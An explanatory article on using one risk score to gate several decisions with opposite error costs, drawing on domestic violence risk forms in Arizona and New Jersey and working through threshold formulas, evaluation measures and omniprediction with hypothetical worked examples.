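# Single risk scores that gate several decisions with opposite error costs

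## What does it mean for one score to gate several decisions?

A risk score is a number or grade that a model or checklist gives a case to express how likely some event is. Courts score defendants, banks score payments, and AI companies score the messages people send to their models. A score gates a decision when an action, such as jailing the defendant or blocking the payment, goes ahead only if the score is high enough. Institutions often let one score gate several actions because computing it once takes little work and everyone can use the same number. But a mistake that does little harm in one action can do severe harm in another.

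### A form with two readers

Police in much of Arizona take a short questionnaire, the Arizona Intimate Partner Risk Assessment Instrument System (APRAIS), to domestic violence calls. It has seven main questions for the victim, including whether her partner has ever choked her, threatened her with a weapon or tried to kill her. Two or three yes answers mean "elevated risk" and four or more mean "high risk" (Websdale, Monahan and Giangobbe, 2018, *Protecting Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*). Either grade triggers police follow-up and a referral to victim advocates, who can help with shelter, counseling and legal matters. The same form also goes to the judge who decides whether to release the accused before trial, and on what conditions. A 2015 state law requires the judge to consider the result.

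In Pima County, which includes Tucson, police completed 4,060 screenings in the year after April 2018, according to the local news site This Is Tucson. About 57% were rated elevated or high, and police referred nearly 2,000 cases to Emerge, the local domestic abuse center. Giangobbe (2023), in *Arizona Intimate Partner Risk Assessment (APRAIS)*, counted 73 agencies using the form by August 2023, out of 127 that routinely answer such calls.

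When the form is used for referral, a false alarm means an advocate phones a woman whose partner would not have seriously hurt her again. She loses a few minutes, and she may be glad of the call anyway. The advocate loses time that someone else needed. Each call takes little time, but the calls add up. Emerge's shelter took in 117 victims through the new protocol in that first year, compared with 53 people through an older procedure in 2017, and its chief executive spoke of a "very significant strain". If the form misses a dangerous case, a woman who is about to be badly hurt gets no call.

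For the judge, a false alarm means that a man who would have done no further serious harm sits in jail without a conviction, while a miss means that the man goes home and attacks his partner. *Bail Reform and Intimate Partner Violence in Maine* (Walton, 2019) describes how this decision is made in another state. Maine law starts from a presumption of release, but at the courthouse in Augusta the lawyers argue for a minute or two and the judge then sets bail. In a hearing that short, a grade on a form can strongly influence the decision.

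### The vocabulary, on 1,000 cases

The outcome is the event that a score is meant to predict. *How Arizona Prosecutors Implemented a Statewide Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (Cramer, Eliason and Ortiz, 2018) defines the APRAIS outcome as a severe re-assault within seven months, one that would cause serious physical injury or death. This excludes less severe assaults and any assault after seven months. A threshold is the score at or above which someone takes an action, and a flag is the yes-or-no signal of whether a case has reached it.

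The table below shows 1,000 hypothetical screenings. The combined share of cases in the elevated and high grades matches Pima County's, but the split between those two grades is an assumption. The risks match those reported by Websdale and colleagues. About 15% of victims in the high grade suffer a severe re-assault, more than ten times the risk in the lowest grade. The risk in the elevated grade is six times that in the lowest.

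| Grade (yes answers) | Cases | Severe re-assault | No severe re-assault | Share re-assaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (0–1) | 430 | 6 | 424 | 1.4% |
| Elevated (2–3) | 250 | 21 | 229 | 8.4% |
| High (4–7) | 320 | 48 | 272 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 75 | 925 | 7.5% |

The outcome occurs in 7.5% of all cases, the base rate shown in the bottom row. A threshold of two yes answers flags 570 cases. Of these, 69 are true positives, cases in which the outcome occurs. The other 501 are false positives, cases in which someone acts although the outcome would not have occurred. The 6 false negatives are cases below the threshold in which nobody acts and the outcome occurs. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives, is 69 out of 570, or 12%.

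Raising the threshold to four cuts the flags to 320 and the false positives to 272, and precision rises slightly, to 15%. But the false negatives rise from 6 to 27. The change spares 229 people a false alarm and leaves 21 more victims without a flag, and no other threshold on this score reduces both kinds of error at once.

Websdale and colleagues call their 15% figure the "true positive rate", but it is the precision, the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurred. Statisticians usually use "true positive rate" for the share of all outcomes that the flag catches, which here is 48 out of 75, or 64%. A judge deciding what to do about a flagged man needs the precision, while a shelter director who wants to know how many women the form misses needs the 64% figure.

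A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the outcome occurs in 30% of cases scored 0.3. One example is the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), a 13-item checklist from Canada. A fact sheet that Wiseman, in *Supplementary Materials*, gave to New Mexico legislators puts repeat domestic violence over about five years at 7% among men who score 0 and 74% among men who score 7 or more. If a police force elsewhere quotes the 74%, the score is calibrated there only if about 74 in 100 such men reoffend. Even then, the figure covers only assaults that police learn about. A calibrated score also may not help anyone decide whom to call, since a form that gave all 1,000 people in the table a risk of 7.5% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish between them.

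### Three arrangements

Decisions that share a score can also share a threshold, so that one cut-off triggers every action. Suppose four yes answers automatically sent an advocate to the victim and put the accused in jail. The 320 high cases would then get both actions and the other 680 would get neither. In Arizona, only the referral follows from the grade. The judge has to consider the result but can choose something milder than jail, such as barring the accused from the victim's home or from having guns. Still, a judge who treats "elevated" as a cue to detain is using the same threshold for jail that triggers a phone call for the referral.

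A single score can also have a different threshold for each action. New Jersey's *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0* (Porrino, 2017) took this approach with ODARA. At a score of 3, which the directive equated with a 34% likelihood of a repeat offense, it presumed that the police officer would seek an arrest warrant. At 5, or 53%, it presumed that the prosecutor would take the harsher step of asking the court to detain the accused. Officials could depart from either presumption in a particular case.

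The remaining option is to build separate scores for separate outcomes. New Jersey also did some of this. Its general pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, gives a defendant one score for the risk of failing to appear in court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a flag for the risk of new violent crime. A man who forgets his court dates poses a different risk from a man who beats his wife, and a single number cannot represent both. The state added ODARA because the general tool left out known predictors of domestic violence.

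But separate scores do not guarantee separate decisions. Under the same New Jersey directive, any one of four results was enough to create the presumption of a warrant: a 3 on failure to appear, a 3 on new criminal activity, a violence flag, or a 3 on ODARA.

Using a separate threshold for each decision is easy to confuse with using a separate score for each, because both seem to tailor the assessment to the decision. Changing the threshold changes how much risk an action requires, but the score still measures the risk of the same outcome. A form that predicts whether a woman's partner will maim her within seven months doesn't measure whether she needs somewhere to sleep tonight, and some women who need a bed will score low on it.

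Websdale and colleagues describe a case in which neither more thresholds nor lower ones would have helped. A patrol officer put the seven questions to a woman who answered no to all of them, often before he had finished asking. Her score was zero, so a threshold low enough to include her would have included everybody. The officer thought she was frightened and flagged the case on his own judgment. She was helped by this evidence from outside the score, which is a good reason for an advocate to call her but would be a very weak reason to keep a man in jail.

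### Why the costs can be opposite

The elevated grade in the table holds 229 people who would be false positives and 21 who would be true positives, or about eleven to one. Most people would accept eleven unnecessary phone calls for each woman reached before a severe assault, but jailing eleven men for months to prevent one such assault is much harder to defend. The two decisions use the same score for the same people, but they have opposite error costs because the false negative is the worse error for the referral and the false positive is the worse error for detention, at least on the view behind a presumption of release.

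Not everyone shares that view. A severe assault can kill, and a reasonable person could think one is worse than a needless detention. The false negative is then the worse error for both actions, so the error costs are not strictly opposite, but the thresholds should still differ. Someone who thinks one assault is as bad as five needless detentions, and also as bad as several hundred needless phone calls, should refer the whole elevated grade and detain nobody in it on the score alone. The conflict arises whenever the ratio between the harms of the two errors differs from one action to the next, even if the same error is worse for both, because that ratio determines where each threshold belongs on a calibrated score.

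Actions also differ in what they achieve when the flag is correct. Detention keeps the accused away from the victim for as long as it lasts. A referral helps only if the victim takes it up and the help works, and Websdale and colleagues advise officers not to imply, without proof, that advocacy services make victims safer. In Pima County's first year, 1,245 people received services through the protocol. A correct flag may therefore prevent fewer assaults if it leads to a referral than if it leads to detention, which counts in favor of detention. The comparison above still holds, mainly because the call is such a small burden.

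The harm from errors also tends to fall on different people. The victim answers the questions, but if the answers mislead, the accused goes to jail and his family goes without him. Unnecessary referrals burden advocates and the other women on a shelter's list, while the victim suffers most of the harm from missed cases. A shelter director who argues for a low shared threshold and a defense lawyer who argues for a high one can both be sincere, and right about their own half of the problem. But neither is harmed by the errors their preferred threshold makes more likely, such as a judge jailing the wrong man under the low one or an advocate never making the call under the high one.

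The division has exceptions, because jailing the accused can hurt the person it is supposed to protect. Under the New Jersey directive, when an accused may have broken a restraining order, officials had to consider whether mandatory detention of up to 48 hours would make things worse for the victim or discourage her from cooperating.

### Conflicting costs and poor accuracy

When Yavapai County was developing the questionnaire that became APRAIS, some judges and magistrates objected that such assessments were close to unconstitutional, since an accused person could lose bail because of an imprecise predictive science. They were objecting both to how often the prediction is wrong and to what the court does to a person when it is. A better questionnaire would resolve the first objection but only partly address the second.

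Suppose someone built a more accurate form. On the same 1,000 cases, its high grade holds 150 people, 50 of whom commit a severe re-assault. The middle grade holds 250, with 22 re-assaults, and the lowest holds 600, with 3. Precision in the high grade has more than doubled, to 33%, and detaining everyone in it would jail 100 people needlessly, down from 272 with the old form. Both sides of the argument should want this large gain. But the middle grade still has about ten people who don't commit a severe re-assault for every one who does. An advocate still has good reason to call the women in those 250 cases, even though a judge has good reason not to jail the men. Only a score that sorted every case correctly would end the disagreement.

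Accuracy, the share of cases that a rule gets right, is the usual measure of a model, but it tends to hide the difference between the two errors because it counts them as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, which few legal or ethical traditions would accept. They found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 machine learning conferences they surveyed. In the table above, a threshold of two gets 493 cases right, a threshold of four gets 701, and flagging nobody gets 925, so choosing the most accurate policy would absurdly mean not using the form at all.

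Even when a score is calibrated, the best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two errors, as Flores and colleagues explain. The judge and the advocate can both believe the score and still need to act at different thresholds.

In disputes, the two problems usually occur together. One way to distinguish them is to ask each decision-maker where they would set the threshold on the existing score. If they all choose the same threshold but are unhappy with the errors that remain, they need a better score or more evidence. If the advocate chooses two and the judge chooses six, a better score will help both, but a single threshold will still be wrong for at least one of them.

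## What does it cost to make several decisions at one threshold?

An advocate who wants to call at two yes answers and a judge who would detain only at six could compromise on four. The harm from this compromise depends on how serious each error is and how many people score between the two preferred thresholds. Decision theory gives a formula for the best shared threshold and for the best separate ones, so anyone can compare the two arrangements on the same cases.

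### The best threshold for one action

Take a person with a calibrated score of p, so that the outcome occurs with probability p. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the outcome would not have occurred, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of acting, meaning the average over many such people, is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is at least as cheap when

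(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives the best threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a slightly more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. C_FP is then the cost of acting needlessly minus the cost of rightly doing nothing, and C_FN is the cost of a miss minus the cost of rightly acting. For example, a phone call takes an advocate's time even when the victim needs it, so the cost of that time is subtracted when calculating C_FN.

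Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, whether the costs are 19 and 1 or 1,900 and 100, so it can make sense to act even when the outcome is unlikely. A single action can also need different thresholds in different cases. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 for annoying the customer, plus the 2% it would have earned. Approving a fraudulent one costs it the whole amount, plus the $20 benefit of stopping the fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is at least 40%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment at about 4%.

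### The best shared threshold

Now let one threshold trigger several actions together. Acting on a person means taking all of them, so a false positive costs the sum of the C_FP and a false negative costs the sum of the C_FN. The same derivation then gives

t_shared = (sum of the C_FP) / (sum of the C_FP and C_FN).

The shared threshold is an average of the separate thresholds, weighted by each action's C_FP + C_FN, so actions with more at stake have more influence on it.

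The formula assumes that the score predicts an outcome relevant to every action and that the error costs add up. The second assumption is only roughly true here. If the court has detained a woman's partner, she may need a shelter bed less urgently, so failing to offer her one matters less.

### A calculation with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 domestic violence cases, each case has a calibrated score for the chance of a new assault. Offering support to the victim has a C_FP of 1 and a C_FN of 19, so its best threshold is 0.05. Detaining the accused has a C_FP of 4 and a C_FN of 1, so its best threshold is 0.8. The best shared threshold is (1 + 4) / (1 + 19 + 4 + 1) = 0.2.

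| Score | Cases | New assault | No new assault | Cost, separate thresholds | Cost, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 588 | 240 | 240 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 225 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 122 | 878 | 615 | 1,065 |

With separate thresholds, advocates offer support in the 400 cases that score 0.10 or more. In 290 of these there would have been no assault, and each needless offer costs 1, or 290 in total. The advocates also miss 12 victims in the lowest group at 19 each, or 228, so errors in support cost 518. The court detains the 50 men who score 0.90. Five of those detentions are needless and cost 4 each, or 20, and the men it releases commit 77 assaults at 1 each, so errors in detention cost 97. The total is 615.

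At the shared threshold, both actions apply to the same 150 cases. Unneeded offers of support fall to 65, at a cost of 65, but the advocates now miss 37 victims, at a cost of 703, so support costs 768. Detention costs 297, of which 260 comes from 65 needless detentions and 37 from assaults by men who go free. The total is 1,065, which is 73% more than before. No other shared threshold has a lower total. A shared threshold of 0.05 would cost 1,690, and one of 0.8 would cost 1,565.

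The extra 450 all comes from the two middle groups. The 250 women in the 0.10 cases are no longer offered support, and 25 of them are assaulted again, which adds 250. The 100 men in the 0.40 cases go to jail, 60 of them needlessly, which adds 200. The other 650 cases get the same treatment either way. Detention at the shared threshold, considered alone, does more harm than good, because detaining nobody would have an error cost of only 122.

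When a shared threshold leads to a different decision than an action's own threshold would, it adds an expected loss of (C_FP + C_FN) multiplied by the distance between the person's score and the action's own threshold. A case scored 0.10 is 0.05 above the threshold for support, where the two error costs add up to 20, so the loss is 1. A case scored 0.40 is 0.40 below the threshold for detention, where the error costs add up to 5, so the loss is 2. Sharing a threshold therefore adds little loss when few people score between the thresholds or when the thresholds are close together. If every middle case had scored 0.02 or 0.90, sharing would have added no loss.

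These costs make a needless detention only four times as bad as an unneeded phone call, which few people would accept. Suppose both detention costs are 100 times larger, so that a needless detention is as bad as 400 unneeded calls. The separate threshold for detention stays at 0.8, because the ratio between the two costs has not changed. But the shared threshold rises to 0.77, which only the top 50 cases reach. The court now jails only people it would also have jailed with its own threshold, so the whole loss falls on the women. Of the 350 who lose their offer of support, 65 suffer a new assault, and the loss from sharing grows from 450 to 950.

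### Why accuracy and AUC can hide the loss

An evaluator who used accuracy would prefer the shared threshold in the original example. If each action in each case counts as one decision, separate thresholds get 1,616 of 2,000 decisions right (81%), and the shared threshold gets 1,796 right (90%). Yet the shared threshold raises the cost by 73%. It is more accurate mainly because it removes 225 unneeded offers of support, and accuracy counts each of these as much as a missed victim. Weighting the two kinds of error equally would be correct only for an action whose best threshold is 0.5.

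The other common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.88 in the example. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. AUC depends only on how the score ranks people, so it stays at 0.88 whatever thresholds the county chooses. It would also stay at 0.88 if a software error divided every score by ten, an example that *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses for cancer risks. In the county, if the thresholds stayed the same, that error would mean that only the 50 highest-scoring women were offered support and no men were jailed, and the total cost would rise from 615 to 1,590.

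AUC summarizes performance across thresholds, but the weights it gives them don't depend on the county's decisions. Baranovski (2026) showed in *One Curve, Different Weights* that it gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20%, and so on. With separate thresholds, the county acts on only two shares, the top 5% for detention and the top 40% for support. Flores and colleagues, drawing on work by the statistician David Hand, object that under AUC, the model's scores determine how much each kind of error matters, although the model was trained only to predict outcomes.

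AUC is still useful, because it detects scores that rank people badly, and such scores can't support either decision well. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend AUC as a measure of ranking and recommend reporting it, but they add that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. In practice, people often rely on it for more than ranking. Flores and colleagues found AUC in 79% of papers with yes-or-no classifiers at a 2024 conference on machine learning in health.

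### Net benefit and the Brier score

Net benefit is a measure that does include the cost ratio. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after multiplying the latter by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of cases. Vickers and colleagues compare the odds to an exchange rate between currencies. At a threshold of 0.05 the odds are 1 to 19, so 19 unneeded offers cancel out one victim reached. At 0.8 they are 4 to 1, so a single needless detention cancels out four justified ones. The table gives the results per 1,000 cases.

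| Who gets the action | Support | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 76 | −3,390 |
| Cases above the shared threshold | 82 | −175 |
| Cases above the action's own threshold | 95 | 25 |

Measured by net benefit, offering support at the shared threshold is only slightly better than offering it to everybody, and detaining people at that threshold is much worse than detaining nobody. The two columns have different units, victims reached in one and justified detentions in the other, so adding 95 and 25 makes no sense.

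The calculation also requires a known threshold, and institutions often have only a vague idea of theirs. The Brier score doesn't require one because it averages over all possible thresholds. It is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the risk score in the example gets 0.063.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) gives two results that together provide a general measure of the cost of sharing a threshold. They apply to a hypothetical set of many actions that use one score, with cost ratios that spread their best thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, and costs scaled so that C_FP + C_FN is 2 for each action. If every action uses its own best threshold, the average cost per case equals the Brier score. If they all use one fixed threshold, the average cost is the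 share of cases that this threshold gets wrong. For the score in the example, the average cost is 0.063 with separate thresholds, 0.102 with a shared threshold of 0.2, and 0.082 with a shared threshold of 0.5, which is the best one for this set of actions.

Calibration matters when thresholds are matched to the cost ratio. In one example, where the model's scores were poor estimates of probability, doing so cut the average cost from 0.51 to 0.33, but choosing thresholds by rank instead cut it to 0.19.

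The Brier score can't show that a county has merged its thresholds, because it assumes that each action uses its own. It also weights a threshold of 90% as heavily as one of 5%, as Baranovski notes, even for someone who uses only one of them. A better score can therefore come with worse decisions at a particular threshold. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tested this on probability estimates from language models. It reports that averaging two estimates never worsens the expected Brier score compared with picking one at random, but that averaging led to costlier decisions in 3 of 20 combinations of model setup and cost ratio.

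Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over the thresholds that people might plausibly use. They tested this on four models that predict breast cancer, where experts have recommended the preventive drug tamoxifen at risks from 1.66% to 3%. A model they had tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other three, 0.042 against 0.026, but it performed best within the recommended range. A score that gates both support and detention would need two such averages, one over thresholds around 0.05 and one over thresholds around 0.8, and a model could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

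### When places are limited

The calculation above let advocates call everyone over the threshold, which the shelter in Tucson, already under strain, might not manage. Suppose they have time for K offers, and P victims in all will suffer a new assault. If TP of the offers go to those victims, the cost is

C_FP × (K − TP) + C_FN × (P − TP).

Since K and P are fixed, only raising TP lowers the cost, whatever the cost ratio. Flores and colleagues use this to show that with a fixed number of places, the best model is the one that finds the most true positives. Advocates should start with the highest score and work down until the places run out, so capacity sets the threshold.

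Limited capacity can remove much of the advantage of separate thresholds. With 150 places, the advocates do best by serving the 150 highest-scoring cases, which are the same cases the shared threshold would have given them, so the error cost for support is 768 either way. A separate threshold for detention still saves 200, but the 250 from a separate support threshold can't be saved until the shelter can make more offers. Each extra offer would go to a woman with a score of 0.10 and, at the cost ratio of 19 to 1, would save 0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 1 = 1 unit, so expanding is worthwhile if a place costs less than 1 unit.

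A limit on places doesn't require every place to be filled, as a quota does. If the advocates had to fill 500 places, the last 100 offers would go to cases that score 0.02 and would do slightly more harm than good. Filling every place would be worse for detention. A jail that filled 150 free cells from the top of the list would take in the 100 men who score 0.40, at a loss of 2 units each.

Institutions can sometimes exceed a capacity limit for the most serious cases. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, modeled a hospital with only three intensive care beds. Letting it convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the benefit lost to the bed limit, although each false positive in a converted bed did more harm. Similarly, a shelter that pays for hotel rooms when it is full should probably require a higher score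 for a hotel room than for an ordinary bed.

### Can liberty and injury go on one scale?

Some people will reject this approach because there is no common unit for months in jail and broken bones. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, concedes that in most medical applications nobody can measure the benefit of a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one.

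The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already implied a ratio between the harms of the two errors. New Jersey's directive presumed that prosecutors would seek detention at a risk of 53%. By the formula above, that presumption makes sense only if a needless request for detention is at most 0.53/0.47, or 1.13, times as bad as a missed one. That ratio is low for a legal system that presumes release, and stating it lets people debate it.

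But the reply does not show that the ratio is justified, or even that anyone chose it. A threshold can come from habit, the number of free cells, or a software default of 0.5. Working out the ratio from the threshold and then using it to defend the threshold would be circular. A justification has to start with the harms. One way to do this, described in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, is to ask how many needless operations someone would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%.

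When researchers asked clinicians from several countries about surgery for ovarian tumors, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, according to Van Calster and colleagues. A patient can choose her own threshold because either error would harm her. In a bail hearing, the two errors harm different people, so neither person's preferences can settle the threshold. Researchers who built models for real arraignments still had to choose a ratio for weighing one error against the other.

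A rough ratio is often enough. In the example, anyone who thinks missing a victim is between 9 and 49 times as bad as an unneeded call would offer support to the same 400 women. Anyone who thinks a needless detention is between two-thirds and 9 times as bad as a missed one would detain the same 50 men. The exact ratio matters only for people who score close to the threshold. *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter whose designers assume that blocking a good email is seven times as bad as letting spam through. For one user it is only three times as bad, so the best threshold is 0.75, but the filter uses 0.875. It wrongly delivers a message with a spam score of 0.8 to that user, but would still handle one at 0.5 or 0.95 correctly.

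The objection applies more strongly to shared thresholds than to separate ones. To set a separate threshold for detention, someone has to compare a needless detention with a missed one, which already means weighing liberty against injury. To set a shared threshold, they also have to decide how many unneeded phone calls are as bad as a needless detention. Separate thresholds avoid that second comparison, and they do at least as well as a shared one whatever its answer, because each action is at its own best threshold. The answer affects only the size of the loss from sharing, as when it grew from 450 to 950 above.

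Some people believe that a court must never jail someone because of a prediction, however accurate, and regard this as a right that no benefit to others can outweigh. Setting a detention threshold that no score reaches would produce the result they want, but the formula would misrepresent their reason, which has nothing to do with costs. They could still accept a threshold of 0.05 for offering support.

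## When can one score serve several decisions, and when can it not?

In the calculation above, support and detention had thresholds of 0.05 and 0.8, yet both used the same score without loss. A score can serve any number of actions if they all depend on the same outcome and the score captures everything known about its probability. Real scores fall short of this. Researchers have found ways to partly compensate, but no threshold helps when the score measures the wrong outcome for one of the actions.

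### Why a true probability is enough

Let x stand for everything an institution knows about a person, and p*(x) for the true probability of the outcome given those facts. Write L(a, 1) for the cost of taking action a if the outcome occurs, and L(a, 0) for its cost if the outcome does not. The expected cost of the action is

p*(x) × L(a, 1) + (1 − p*(x)) × L(a, 0).

The facts in x affect this sum only through p*(x). Two people with the same p* therefore have the same best action, and a decision-maker who knows p* gains nothing from knowing the rest of x. If the choice is whether to act, the best decision changes at the threshold derived earlier. A different action has different costs, so its threshold differs, but it needs the same p*. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the general result that acting on p* does at least as well on average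 as acting on any other prediction, whatever the costs and however many actions are available.

Many medical decisions can share one risk score. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person's chance of having COVID-19, which matters both for whether she should go for a stroll and for whether she should go to work in a nursing home. Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card payment example, the threshold depends on the amount, so the bank needs to know the amount but doesn't need a second fraud score.

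A calibrated score that falls short of p* gives a weaker assurance, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes as "no surprises" and "no regrets". If someone treats a perfectly calibrated score as the true probability, their average cost will match what they expected, and no other way of turning that score into actions would have had a lower average cost. This holds for every set of costs at once. But the comparison is only with other uses of the same score, so even the form that gave everyone a risk of 7.5% would cause no regrets in this sense.

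A miscalibrated score can work well for one action and still lead to wrong decisions when a second is added. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half of all predictions are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the outcome occurs in 20% of the first half and 80% of the second. With a threshold of 0.5, these scores lead to the same decisions as the true risks would. But a second action with a threshold of 0.3 would apply to everyone scored 0.4, although their real risk is only 0.2. If C_FP and C_FN add up to 1, the expected cost for each of these people is 0.1 higher than if they had been left alone. Years of good results with one action are therefore weak evidence that a score is ready for another.

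### Competing with a limited set of rules

Nobody knows p* for real people, and Gibbs and Tibshirani show that getting close to the best result in every possible decision is about as hard as learning p* itself. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the worst loss from using a prediction p is at most twice the average gap between p and p*, and at least 1/210 of the square of that gap. If the facts about a person are k continuous measurements, and we can assume only that p* changes gradually with them, the gap may shrink no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of past cases. With ten measurements, halving the gap at that rate takes 2^12, or 4,096, times as much data.

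Machine learning practitioners usually pick one set of error costs and train a model to keep them low. Changing that model's threshold afterwards may not make it suitable for other costs. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example with two measurements, x1 and x2, where the true probability is x1/(x1 + x2). At a threshold of 0.5, the line between acting and not acting is x1 = x2. At 0.2, it is x2 = 4 × x1. A checklist that adds up fixed points for each measurement can only produce parallel lines, and these two aren't parallel, so the points that work best for one threshold are wrong for the other, even though both decisions concern the same outcome. Recalibrating the total doesn't help, because people with the same total still get the same estimated risk.

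Gopalan and colleagues proposed a more modest goal, omniprediction. Choose a comparison class C, a set of decision rules such as all short checklists, and a family of loss functions, meaning ways of assigning costs to actions and outcomes. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function L in the family,

average of L(k_L(p(x)), y) ≤ lowest average of L(c(x), y) for any rule c in C, plus ε.

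Here y is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and ε is a small allowance for error. The function k_L gives the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability, which for a yes-or-no action means applying the threshold. The same predictor has to work for every loss function, even though the best rule in C can differ between them. An institution with an omnipredictor can add an action next year, work out its threshold and be sure of doing nearly as well as it would with the best rule in C for that action.

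The original way to build one relies on multicalibration, a condition from fairness research that requires a score to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. For example, 25 of the 250 domestic violence cases that scored 0.10 led to a new assault. Suppose 50 of the accused men had just lost their jobs, and 13 of them commit a new assault (26%), compared with 12 of the other 200 (6%). The score is calibrated over all 250 but not within either group. This doesn't affect the existing decisions, since advocates should still call all 250 women and the court should still detain none of the men. Then the county introduces GPS tags, with a cost of 1 for a needless tag and 4 for an assault by an untagged man, so it should tag men whose risk is above 0.2. Using the score, it tags none of the 250, and the 25 assaults cost 100. Tagging only the men who had lost their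 jobs would cost 85, made up of 37 for needless tags and 48 for the other 12 assaults. A score that was multicalibrated for job loss would have given the two groups 0.26 and 0.06, so the county would have tagged only the men who had lost their jobs.

This also shows why multicalibration is enough for yes-or-no rules. A rule in the comparison class might tag every man who has just lost his job. If the score is multicalibrated, then among people who score 0.10, the outcome occurs in 10% of those the rule tags and 10% of those it doesn't. Knowing whether the rule tags someone with that score doesn't help predict the outcome, so the same action is best for both groups. This holds at every score, so no rule in the class can do better than a threshold on the score.

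Gopalan and colleagues proved a broader version for all loss functions that are convex, meaning that they never bend downward, and that don't change too steeply. They also found that a score that is multicalibrated for a class of functions may fail for non-convex losses, and may do worse than rules that put a threshold on a function in the class. The second limit matters in practice because many institutions use such rules, for example a checklist total with a cut-off. The guarantee covers these rules only if the thresholded rules themselves are in the class.

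### How much data this takes

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows that omniprediction can be done with roughly as many cases as learning a good rule for a single loss function. The result holds for yes-or-no outcomes and a very broad family of losses, including non-convex ones. According to the paper, learning a rule for a single loss takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 4 times as many cases. An earlier method for omniprediction needed about 1/ε^10, which means 1,024 times as many cases to halve the error.

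The method requires less than full calibration. It uses proper calibration, which requires only that the errors roughly cancel out on each side of any threshold. This is enough because a decision-maker who uses a threshold needs to tell a score of 0.31 from 0.32 only if the threshold lies between them. The method combines this with multiaccuracy, which requires that the errors are uncorrelated with a set of tests built from the comparison rules and the loss functions.

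Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that the older route, through multicalibration, is slower. Once the error is already small, halving it again takes about 4 times as many cases for omniprediction, but at least about 5.7 times as many for multicalibration. The gap arises because checking calibration takes many people with the same score, which favors a few coarse grades, while staying accurate across many groups favors fine ones. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) add in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the gap exists only under the most common measure of calibration error, the average distance between each score and its observed frequency.

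Okoroafor and colleagues' predictor picks at random from many rules each time it makes a prediction, so two defendants with identical files could get different scores, which would trouble a court. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for losses that reward honest probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, then removed it in general, with almost no increase in the amount of data needed.

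Most institutions already have a score and would rather adjust it than replace it. They can do this well with pool adjacent violators, a method from the 1950s. Suppose a form has grades 1 to 4 with equal numbers of people in each, and the observed rates of new assault are 4%, 12%, 8% and 20%. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 10%. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this one adjustment does as well for every decision as the best adjustment chosen for that decision that never reverses the order of the scores. A county can therefore recalibrate once for all its users.

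It can't prove that nothing better exists, though. The same paper shows that no finite amount of data can rule out a large gain from some adjustment, even if only smooth adjustments are allowed. Auditors can check a weaker property called smooth calibration, which tolerates small shifts in the scores, but *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that smooth calibration alone doesn't protect every decision-maker. The paper's remedy is to add a little noise to the scores before using them.

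### What the guarantee leaves out

An omnipredictor only has to do as well as the rules in its comparison class. The patrol officer who flagged a frightened woman despite her score of zero used a fact that no rule based on her answers could use. So a score might be an omnipredictor for every checklist built from the form and still miss her.

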